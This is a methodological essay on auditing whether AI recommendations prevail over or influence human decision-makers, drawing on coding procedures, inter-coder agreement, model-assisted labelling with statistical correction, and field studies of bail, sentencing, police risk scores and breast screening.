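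Auditors should interview people on both sides of a dispute, since winners and losers have different reasons to misremember it. Dahl's account of redevelopment in New Haven leaned on the mayor and his chief administrator, who were both on the winning side. When the AI preference prevailed, auditors should interview the principal and whoever argued for the recommendation. A language model's saved output is better evidence of why it made the recommendation than an answer it gives months later, which would be a newly generated explanation.

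Coders should not rely on recollection alone. If someone remembers disagreeing but no record from the time supports this, coders should mark the case as unknown and report the number of such cases. They will miss some real disputes this way, especially in offices where people settle things by talking, but otherwise the results would depend on who tells the best story.

For each code, the coder should also note the document that supports it. Degner and Leuffen's (2016) codebook for the Eurozone project similarly required eight research groups, each handling a different set of proposals, to follow one procedure and document their steps so that others could repeat them.

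### A procurement dispute from first record to final score

In the invented example, the city needs a company to scan the benefit office's paper files. The current supplier and a cheaper rival have both bid. An AI system ranks the bids, and a procurement manager, the principal, chooses one.

- **3 March, 9:05.** The manager records her prior judgement: all the work should go to the current supplier.
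- **3 March, 9:40.** The system recommends giving all the work to the rival.
- **11 March.** The manager emails a finance officer. She would like to check the rival's references, but the old contract ends on 17 March and there is no time.
- **12 March.** The minutes of a meeting state that everyone agreed the rival offered the best value.
- **14 March.** The city signs contracts that give the rival 70% of the work and the current supplier 30%.
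- **July.** The rival misses several deadlines, and the city moves all the work back to the current supplier.

The first two entries show that the decision was contested. Coders record the outcome as of 14 March, when the city signed. They use a scale from 0, for giving everything to the current supplier, to 100, for giving everything to the rival. The manager is at 0, the system at 100 and the outcome at 70. They code the outcome as a compromise, with an AI share of 0.7.

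In interviews, the finance officer remembers that the price persuaded the manager, but the manager says she ran out of time. The manager's email of 11 March supports her account, so the coders code the route as time pressure. Without the email, they would have coded the route as unknown, but the outcome code would have been the same.

At the second reading, on 14 September, the coders add "reversed later". They still code the outcome as a compromise, not a win for the manager, because the city moved the work after the rival failed to deliver, not because it reconsidered her original objection. The final entry is a compromise with an AI share of 0.7, reached under time pressure and later reversed. The AI win rate counts it as a contested decision but not as an AI win, and an average of AI shares includes it as 0.7.

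An auditor who had only the minutes would have found no disagreement. One who arrived in September and relied on interviews might have heard that everyone had doubted the rival from the start.

### Agreement between coders

At least two people should code the same files without seeing each other's answers. If each team codes only its own files, nobody can tell whether the teams apply the rules the same way. Suppose two coders read 100 contested decisions and, for simplicity, use only two codes.

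| | Second coder: AI win | Second coder: principal win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI win | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First coder: principal win | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 25 = 85 cases, or 85%. But two coders who assigned codes at random would also agree quite often, because both use "AI win" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first coder records an AI win in 70% of cases and the second in 65%, so by chance they would both do so in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of cases. By chance they would both record a principal win in 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%. Expected agreement is therefore 56%, and

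kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

The coders achieved about two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.82.

Kappa also depends on how common each code is. If the coders had agreed on 83 AI wins and two principal wins, and disagreed on the other 15 cases, with one coder choosing "AI win" in eight and the other in seven, they would still have agreed on 85% of the cases. But kappa would have been only about 0.13, because two coders who nearly always write "AI win" will agree most of the time whatever they read. In an office where the AI preference almost always prevails, a low kappa may mean that the sample contains too few principal wins to test the coders properly. Auditors should publish the table of agreements as well as kappa.

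The AI win rate would be 75% if a third coder decided that all 15 disputed cases were AI wins, and 60% if none were. The pattern of disagreement can also reveal a vague rule. If most of the ten cases in the top right cell were half-granted claims, the coders probably disagree about what counts as a compromise, and the auditors should rewrite that rule and have both coders start again on new files. They should calculate agreement separately for the route codes, where it will probably be lower.

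Agreement does not prove that the coders are right. Two people who read the same misleading minutes will make the same mistake.

### Language models as coders

Reading files is slow, and a language model could code thousands of them. However, its mistakes would not cancel out if it tended to err in one direction. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that statistical tests based on uncorrected model labels produced false positives in 30–38% of cases, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Adding some human labels without a correction did not solve the problem.

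Auditors can measure and correct for a model's coding error by having people code a random sample of the same decisions. Suppose an audit has 2,200 contested decisions. A model codes all of them, and people code a random 200 without seeing the model's answers. The model codes 70% of the other 2,000 as AI wins. In the sample, it codes 72% as AI wins, while the human coders put the figure at 64%. The model therefore overstates AI wins by eight points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the other 2,000 is 70 − 8 = 62%.

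This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which in this example becomes

estimate = λ × 70% + (64% − λ × 72%)

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. The estimate is 62% at λ = 1, 63% at λ = 0.5, and 64% at λ = 0, where it is the human coders' figure. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the bias cancels because the model's average on the check sample and its average on the other cases estimate the same quantity. The bias does not cancel if people check only the short files or the ones their manager picks.

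Using the model can make the estimate more precise. Suppose that, of the 200 checked cases, the model alone codes 20 as AI wins and the human coders alone code 4 that way. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 6.7 for the human codes alone. Without the model, people would have to code about 340 files to do as well. If the counts were instead 38 and 22, the model and human averages would still be 72% and 64%, but the margin at λ = 1 would be 7.8 points, worse than ignoring the model. Reducing λ to about 0.3 would lower the margin to 6.3. The model can also help more if it reports a probability for each code instead of a single answer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full set of probabilities can materially affect the precision of estimates that combine model and human labels.

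Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues developed in 2023, applies a similar correction to each case. It suits questions such as whether AI wins are more common among claimants with rent arrears. The method uses the chance that people will check a case, much as the audit uses inclusion probabilities. Suppose that chance is one in ten, and the model wrongly codes ten principal wins as AI wins, scoring each 1 instead of 0. On average, people check one of the ten. The method changes that case's score to 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 and leaves the other nine at 1, so the ten scores add up to zero, the correct total. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for both methods, including the ppi_py package for Python and the dsl package for R.

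An overall correction can still leave large errors within groups. Suppose the 200 checked cases consist of 150 routine decisions and 50 major ones, and the model overcounts AI wins by three among the routine decisions and by 13 among the major ones. The average error is 8 points, but it is 2 points for routine decisions and 26 for major ones. Subtracting 8 everywhere would leave the estimate for major decisions 18 points too high. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models made patterned errors when labelling online conversations. Agreement with human labels did not reveal these errors, and correcting for measured error rates did not fix them. The paper recommends stratifying the check sample by the pattern under study and basing the final estimate on human labels, using the model to help choose which items people read. Auditors would therefore need to check enough cases in every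 stratum for which they intend to publish a figure.

The corrections also align the model with the human coders, who may be wrong or divided. According to *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), the corrections assume a single true answer. That is reasonable for whether the office paid a claim, but less so for whether a caseworker was persuaded or merely deferred. When coders have defensible reasons for reading the same note differently, the audit should give a separate estimate for each reading. People should code everything if the audit is small enough. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

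Using an AI system to code whether the AI prevailed also creates a conflict of interest. The model's developer may also supply the system under audit, which would give it the same interest in the result as a supplier has in the stakes weights. The model may also favor recommendations it would have made itself, for instance by coding a caseworker as persuaded when they only gave in. Bicchi and Arregui suggest comparing several models to reduce bias in political research, but they add that all the models may share a bias. Using a different supplier's model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't rule out bias.

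Human checks of a random sample protect against average bias whatever its cause, provided the checks are independent of the model. The auditors should save all the model's codes before they draw the sample, so that nobody can take more care over the files that people will read. The human coders should also work from the original records. If they read the model's summaries instead, they may repeat its mistakes, and the measured error could be close to zero when the real error is large.

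## What override records show and what they leave out

The override rate, the share of all AI recommendations that people reject, is the closest measure institutions already have of who prevails. An office whose logs link recommendations to outcomes can calculate it without asking anyone for a prior judgement. But like the rejection rates for Claude Code, it is the contest rate multiplied by the share of contests that people win, and an audit needs to separate these two factors.

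In the invented housing-benefit office, caseworkers disagreed with the system on 1,100 of 10,000 decisions, and the office rejected the system's recommendation in 295 of those cases. The contest rate is 11% and the override rate is 2.95%. People won about 27% of the contests, counting every rejection as a win for them, though some might end in a compromise. A second office with the same number of decisions would have the same override rate if its caseworkers disagreed with the system only 295 times and won every time. The AI win rate is 73% in the first office and zero in the second. The two offices' logs could still be identical, because the 805 disputes that caseworkers lost in the first office look like agreement.

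This breakdown of the override rate assumes that people reject a recommendation only if they disagreed with it from the start. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) simplifies its model with a similar assumption, that a recommendation can only move a person towards the recommended action. These assumptions will usually be close to the truth, but an undecided caseworker may end up rejecting the recommendation, and one who dislikes the system may reject advice that matches what she would have decided alone. Auditors who have records of caseworkers' prior judgements should count such overrides separately.

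If the assumption holds, the AI win rate is 1 − r/c, where r is the override rate and c is the contest rate. Since c must be between r and 100%, the AI win rate must be between zero and 1 − r. A low override rate barely narrows this range. With a rate of 2.95%, for example, the AI win rate could be anything from zero to 97%. With an override rate of 60%, the AI preference prevailed in at most 40% of contests, so people won most of them.

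Changes in the number of overrides over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose overrides in the invented office fall from 295 to 150 the following year. The system may have improved, so that caseworkers disagree with it only about 560 times and still win 27% of the disputes. Or they may disagree as often as before and win only 14%. A manager who sees only the drop in overrides could conclude in either case that the system had improved.

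The log is still useful when combined with a sample of prior judgements. If the invented office has a complete log of its 295 overrides, the auditors need the sample only to estimate the number of contests. From their 600 claims, they estimate 1,100 contests, give or take about 275. The AI win rate is again 73%, but the margin of error falls from 10.7 percentage points to about 7, without the auditors reading any more files.

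### Judges and risk scores

The best field evidence on overrides comes from American courts, where many judges see a risk score and a recommendation but keep the final decision. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research published mainly between 2010 and 2025. They found that judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In the first randomised field trial, for instance, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time.

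*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and, separately, for the risk of missing a court date. It recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where the tool recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release. The overall override rate was 18%.

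The combined figure hides a difference between the two kinds of advice. By the formula above, the tool prevailed in at most 46% of the disputes over detention recommendations, so judges won most of those. For release recommendations the limit is 88%, so either side could have won most of the disputes.

Even these limits are approximate, because the researchers coded whether the defendant was detained or released, which can depend on whether the defendant could pay the bail that the judge set. If the tool recommended release and a judge set the same bail for two people, the data could show an override for the poorer one and compliance for the richer one. Angelova and colleagues defend the coding on the grounds that judges generally set high bail to detain people, which is plausible but does not cover every case.

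The court also kept no record of what judges thought before they saw the recommendation. Judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, from a report that displayed the scores and the recommendation. That report must have produced some of the apparent agreement. Release rates fall by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention, although defendants just above and below that score should be very similar. So some judges who followed a recommendation to detain would probably have released a very similar defendant if the report had been different. (The displayed score changes at the same point, so the recommendation may not account for the whole drop.) Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations.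 Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and an override count would record those extra decisions as agreement.

An override can also reflect two kinds of disagreement. A judge may accept the tool's ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them, or she may think the ranking is wrong. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing the defendants each judge released with those the tool would have chosen at the same release rate. A judge who only wanted a different release rate would do as well as the tool. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from differences in judges' release rates.

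The study found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rate. The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. These conclusions assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. Most important for an audit, the better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so an institution could not have told them apart by counting overrides.

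### A tool that Virginia's judges gradually stopped using

Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide in July 2002 to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that when the tool recommended diversion, judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases and overrode it in 56%. Judges also diverted about 16% of the offenders for whom the tool did not recommend it.

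To test whether the tool affected sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and just below the score at which it stopped recommending diversion. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But the gap in sentence length was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tool may have drawn judges' attention at first because it was new and they had just been trained on it, or they may have tried it and found it unhelpful. One judge who was asked about risk assessment dismissed it, comparing it to going to psychics.

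In those later years, judges still diverted 35–40% of the offenders whom the tool classed as low-risk, down from 45–50% at the start. A log would count each diversion as a case in which the judge followed the tool. But the recommendation no longer had a detectable effect, at least near the cutoff, so many of the judges had probably reached the same decision on their own. The bail data had the opposite problem, because apparent agreement included decisions that the report had changed.

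The overrides in Virginia varied with the offender's age. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert offenders under 23 than older ones with the same risk score and recommended sentence. The tool counted youth as a risk factor because young people reoffend more often, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised the incarceration rate of young offenders by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. An auditor could reasonably treat this as a single policy dispute, repeated in many cases, which the judges mostly won. The version of the article published in 2024 likewise describes the pattern of deviations as a sign that judges had other objectives.

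Virginia's records are also incomplete in ways that affect the rate. Only about 70% of the offenders who seemed eligible had a risk assessment on file, partly because the researchers defined eligibility too broadly, but also because court staff were less likely to complete the form when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. Most felony convictions in the state come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors have a large say in the resulting sentences. Some of the 56% may therefore be overrides by a prosecutor that the judge approved as part of a plea agreement.

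### A police score that officers rarely changed

Spain's VioGén system helps police assess the danger to women who have suffered gender-based violence. It assigns one of several risk levels, each with its own protection measures, from occasional checks to intensive surveillance. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and concludes that they are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, repeats the figure and says that human oversight has become a formality.

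The figure is older than these accounts suggest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. The interior ministry has since overhauled the system and introduced VioGén 2 in 2025. The new version has no "no risk" category, requires officers to collect qualitative information in interviews, and adds personal protection plans. The 2014 figure is therefore poor evidence about what officers do with the new ratings.

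The override rate is also weaker evidence of deference than it looks. A rate of 5% would be alarming if officers disagreed with 40% of the scores, but unremarkable if they disagreed with only 5%. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas Foundation both describe a power to raise the score, and neither mentions a power to lower it. If officers could only raise it, an officer who thought the system exaggerated the danger could not correct the score, and the records would count her case as agreement.

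Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis which found that 55 of 247 women murdered after a police assessment had been rated at low or negligible risk. For each of those 55 cases, an auditor would want to know what the officer thought before seeing the score, but the override record doesn't show this. If the officer sensed greater danger but deferred to the system, she needed more confidence or more authority to overrule it. If she also judged the risk to be low, the freedom to override would not have helped, and both she and the system needed better information.

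### Why the rates differ so much

| Setting | Recommendations that people rejected | Highest AI win rate this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented housing-benefit office | 2.95% | 97% |
| VioGén, figure from 2014 | 5% | 95% |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city, advice to release | 12% | 88% |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city, advice to detain | 54% | 46% |
| Virginia, advice to divert | 56% | 44% |
| Kentucky, default of release without money bail | about 67% | about 33% |

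The Kentucky figure comes from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, and describes how the median judge treated defendants with low or moderate risk scores.

Override rates vary partly because of the type of case. In the invented office, caseworkers reject 2% of recommendations on routine decisions and 21% on major ones. If the number of major decisions doubled to 1,000 out of 10,000, the overall override rate would rise from 2.95% to 3.9%, even if caseworkers treated each kind the same way as before. The rate can also depend on what counts as one decision, as it does for plans and permission prompts in Claude Code.

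Judges also have more freedom than most officials. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could override the tool for any reason. Pretrial officers in the same city, who prepared the reports, could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the judges. This difference suggests that the approval rule discouraged overrides, though the officers may have disagreed with the tool less often. Nearly all the officers' overrides were recommendations to detain, whereas a substantial share of the judges' overrides released people.

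A required justification probably has a similar effect, as a comparison from Virginia suggests. Judges there must give a written reason for sentencing outside the state's guideline range, and about 80% of sentences comply. A recommendation of diversion from the risk tool added diversion to the options that counted as compliant, so judges could still impose an ordinary sentence within the range without explaining why. They followed the recommendation less than half the time. A range is easier to comply with than a single option, so the written-reason requirement cannot account for the whole difference. Still, an auditor comparing two offices should check what each one requires of people who reject a recommendation.

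Staff sometimes override an AI system even when doing so requires approval. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. They were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Evidently they could recognise at least some of the errors. An average override rate would not show this, because it combines the cases with faulty scores and the rest.

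Outside pressure can change how often people override a tool, even when the tool stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An auditor who collected records only in the weeks before an election would have overestimated the tool's usual authority.

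The evidence about workload is less direct. Sanz Gallardo lists it among the reasons why Spanish officers accept the automatic score, along with the need for standard procedures and the tendency to anchor on the first rating they see. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measurement. An office could test it by comparing overrides on busy and quiet days, but it would also need caseworkers' judgements from before they saw the score, since fatigue can stop them from forming a view as well as from defending one.

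Tool quality matters too, and the tools in the court studies were fairly weak. Most were point systems that added up facts such as age and previous convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges therefore had good reason to ignore some of the advice. Staff may be less willing to reject recommendations from a current language model that gives a fluent argument for each case.

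These differences help explain why general conclusions about deference conflict. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that people typically defer to automated tools, and that letting them override recommendations mostly fails to improve outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance among judges. Both could be right, since a judge with wide discretion and a weak tool is in a different position from an official who must ask permission to disagree. But the court evidence does not rule out deference when judges followed the advice, because hardly anyone recorded what the judges would have decided without it.

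Companies may have less evidence about overrides than courts do. Young describes the dashboard for Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, which counts someone as an active user after one intentional action in 28 days. A more detailed classification counts people as "habitual users" only if they used the assistant in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Neither measure shows whether they accepted what it proposed. Hiring is an exception, because firms can compare a recommendation with the person they hired. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. But a manager's override rate does not show how often she disagreed with a recommendation and followed it anyway.

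### Two readings before arbitration

Breast screening can produce a much better record. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third radiologist or a panel arbitrates if they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests. If an AI system replaces one of the two, and the remaining radiologist reads the images without seeing its result, the clinic has a human judgement and an AI recommendation on file before anyone settles the case, without extra paperwork.

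An invented clinic with 10,000 scans shows what such a record can reveal.

| Invented screening clinic | Disagreements | Arbitrators chose the radiologist's reading | Arbitrators chose the AI reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist would recall the woman | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Only the AI system would recall her | 280 | 225 | 55 |
| Total | 400 | 295 | 105 |

The clinic rejected the AI reading in 295 of 10,000 cases, the same rate as the housing-benefit office. But the AI reading prevailed in only 105 of the clinic's 400 disputes, or 26%, compared with 73% in the office. The clinic can calculate this share because it also counts the disputes that the radiologist lost.

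It should publish both rows of the table. The AI system prevailed in 42% of disputes when it advised against a recall and in 20% when it advised one. These figures depend partly on how suspicious a scan must look before the system recommends a recall, a threshold the clinic sets. If the clinic lowered the threshold, the system would flag more doubtful scans, arbitrators would probably dismiss most of them, and the AI win rate would fall even though arbitrators trusted the system as much as before.

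The radiologist's reading is also an imperfect substitute for the principal's prior judgement, because the arbitrator makes the final decision and usually sees both readings first. If she knows which one came from the AI system, the label may influence her. The clinic could hide the labels, or have her read the scan before she sees either result. It could also compare current arbitrations with older ones. If the second radiologist used to prevail in 45% of arbitrations, and the AI system that replaced that radiologist prevails in 26%, then either arbitrators give the system less credit than they gave a colleague, or its objections are weaker. Blind arbitration of a random subset of cases would help distinguish these explanations.

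All this depends on the two readings being independent. Some software marks suspicious areas on the image before the radiologist looks at it, so her reading may already reflect the system's. Other software decides which scans get a second reader. A scan that it sends to only one radiologist never reaches arbitration, even if a second would have disagreed with the first.

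## Prevailing is not the same as having influence

Suppose a caseworker in the invented housing-benefit office wants to grant a claim, the AI system recommends refusal, and the office refuses the claim. An audit would count this as a win for the AI. But the caseworker's supervisor reads every claim of this kind and would have refused this one without seeing the recommendation, so the AI's preference prevailed without affecting the decision.

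The political philosopher Brian Barry separated prevailing from having influence in his 1980 essay *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* Barry defined success as how often someone gets the outcome they want. Luck is how often they would get it without doing anything, and decisiveness is how much their own efforts add, so success = luck + decisiveness. A voter who always happens to agree with the majority is very successful, but almost entirely through luck.

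Robert Dahl had made a related point in *The Concept of Power* (1957), a year before he published his test for a ruling elite. He defined power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands every car to keep to the right, the drivers will comply, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. Dahl measured power as the chance that people do something when the powerful person acts, minus the chance that they do it when he doesn't. Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) defines power in terms of preferences instead of actions. An actor has power over an outcome if the actor's preferences about it help to cause it. This covers an employer who never needs to give an order because her staff guess what she wants.

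An AI system has influence under Dahl's definition if the outcome would have been different had people not seen its recommendation, and under Nagel's if the outcome would have been different had it recommended something else. Researchers have run field experiments on both.

Auditing only contested decisions removes the most common kind of luck, because it excludes cases where the principal already wanted what the system recommended. But the system can still prevail by luck if a supervisor wanted the same outcome, if the principal changed her mind for her own reasons, or if the recommended outcome is the default when nobody acts before a deadline.

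The restriction can even add some luck, because some disputes arise from a mistake in the principal's first judgement, and a second look would often bring her closer to the system's view without any help from the system. In their stock-picking experiment, Rahman and colleagues found that people who started further from the AI system's ranking tended to move further towards it (a correlation of 0.40). This tendency is partly arithmetic. Someone who starts as far from a ranking as possible can only stay put or move closer, so a correlation would appear even if people reshuffled their rankings at random.

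### The rich and the middle class in American policy

Political scientists have faced the same problem when asking whose wishes United States policy follows. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used data on 1,779 policy issues and a single statistical model to estimate the effects of average citizens' preferences, economic elites' preferences and interest groups' positions, each with the others held constant. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

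In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same 1,779 policies to count how often each side won when the rich and the middle class disagreed. The data come from survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, with people at the 90th percentile of income representing the rich and those at the 50th representing the middle class. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 policies (89.6%) and disagreed on 185. The rich won 98 of the disagreements (53%) and the middle class won 87 (47%), a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41).

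A group could win by getting a policy it favoured or by blocking one it opposed.

| Majority in favour | Policies | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich only | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle class only | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| Total | 185 | 60 | 125 |

Most proposals failed whoever favoured them, which helped the middle class because they more often opposed change. If the government had ignored both groups and used a lottery to choose which 60 policies to adopt, the rich would have won about 47% of the contests on average. In Barry's terms, luck explains 47 points of their 53% success rate but not the other six. The adoption rates show the same small advantage. The government adopted 37% of the policies that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle class favoured. Branham and colleagues call this difference statistically significant (p = 0.05), but an ordinary two-sided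 test on their counts gives about 0.09, so even this small advantage is uncertain.

The two papers differ partly because the groups' preferences were so similar that a statistical model has trouble separating their effects. The correlation was 0.94, though Gilens and Page put it at 0.78 after adjusting for measurement error. Among policies on which both majorities agreed, Branham and colleagues found that adoption was about 10 percentage points more likely when the rich were keener than the middle class. This could be a sign of influence, but a count of contests would miss it. An audit of an AI system would have a similar gap if the system's recommendations mainly affected undecided caseworkers.

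Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if policymakers followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' levels of support differ. The middle class may therefore get much of what it wants because the affluent want it too. People who work with an AI system could be in the same position. If their views nearly always match its recommendations, they will seldom lose, whether or not anyone listens to them.

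A group can also achieve a high success rate by taking stands mainly when it expects to win. Gilens and Page discuss a study by Mark Smith of 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a public stand. The chamber's success rate appears to have been fairly high, but Smith did not treat that as proof of influence. Gilens and Page explain that such a "batting-average" would be valid only if groups took stands without regard to their chances of winning. Dahl's 1957 essay describes a more extreme case, a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. A simple count of wins would rank this chameleon among the most powerful senators. An AI system trained to predict an office's final decisions could win most of its disputes with junior staff in the same way.

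### Withholding the recommendation by lottery

Nobody can hide the preferences of the rich from Congress at random, but an office can hide a recommendation from a caseworker. The auditors let the system produce a recommendation on every claim, then use a lottery to decide which ones the caseworker sees. Influence is the difference between two match rates:

influence = (share of outcomes that match the AI preference when people see the recommendation) − (share that match it when they do not)

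The second share is what Barry calls luck, and the difference between the two shares is what he calls decisiveness. To calculate that difference, the office also has to save the hidden recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this running the tool "silently". The lottery matters because managers who chose the cases themselves might show recommendations mainly on difficult claims, and the two groups would then differ for reasons unrelated to the system.

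In the invented office, the AI preference prevailed in 805 of 1,100 contested decisions, or 73%. Suppose that when the auditors hide the recommendation, the outcome still matches the AI preference in 20% of contested decisions, because supervisors step in or people change their minds. The system's influence on contested decisions is then 53 percentage points, and about 220 of the 805 decisions would have matched its preference anyway. If the other 8,900 decisions match the AI preference with or without the recommendation, the match rate for the whole office is 97% with it and 91% without it, so the overall influence is about six points.

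The overall figure does not require anyone to record a prior judgement. This avoids the risk that writing one down makes people stick to it, and the comparison includes claims on which caseworkers were undecided. A simple random sample of 600 claims, half with the recommendation hidden, would give a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Prior judgements are still useful for finding out which decisions the system changed.

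### A trial in a Wisconsin court

The best-known field trial of this kind took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from 1,891 first court appearances. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the arrested person on a signed promise to return. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used age and criminal history to score each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate which cases got even numbers, because only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which came next.

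Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts needed to calculate the tool's influence.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision matched it, recommendation hidden | Judge's decision matched it, recommendation shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 points |
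| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 points |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time in the first randomised field trial. That is close to how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation when they had not seen it. When they had seen it, the match rate was 75.5%. So nearly all the apparent compliance was luck in Barry's sense, and the tool's influence was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10.

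The counts also give a rough estimate of the AI win rate. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases decided without it and 24.5% of cases decided with it. If the tool never pushed the judge away from its own advice, this 5.6-point drop means it prevailed in about 19% of potential disagreements (5.6/30.1). An override log would have shown only the 24.5%, which is compatible with any AI win rate up to 75.5%.

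Berger and colleagues use a similar calculation for experiments that did not record people's first answers. They compare people with and without advice on each case, then average over the cases. They set the acceptance rate to zero for cases where people moved away from the advice. This can make the average too high, because chance movements towards the advice count but those away from it do not.

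Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, even though the match rate rose. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases without the recommendation and 26% with it, because both kinds of match became more common and the extra bail and extra releases nearly cancelled out. An audit that compared only the number of refusals in a benefit office could miss influence in the same way. The early data also suggest that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, though Imai and colleagues treat this as tentative.

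### What happens when people learn from the system

Hiding some recommendations but not others from the same person can underestimate the system's influence. A caseworker who has read hundreds of recommendations may start to decide as the system would, even on claims where she cannot see its advice. Her decisions then match the hidden recommendations more often, so the measured influence shrinks although the real influence has grown. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that earlier cases affected later ones but acknowledged, as Wang and Baiocchi note, that their test might be too weak to detect such an effect.

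Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose assigning people, instead of cases, to different schedules. Some people always see the recommendations, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them on different dates. This design can separate four effects. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects for results such as patients' health, but an audit could calculate them for match rates.

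Suppose that in the invented office, caseworkers who have never seen a recommendation make decisions that match the AI preference 91% of the time. The figure rises to 94% when they first see recommendations and to 97% after a year of seeing them. If the office then hides the recommendation, the figure falls to 95%. The immediate effect is 94 − 91 = 3 points, and the habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is 97 − 94 = 3 points. They add up to the global effect of 6 points. The "skilling" effect, the change that remains when the tool is gone, is 95 − 91 = 4 points. A case-by-case lottery at the end of the year would compare 97% with 95% and find an influence of only 2 points.

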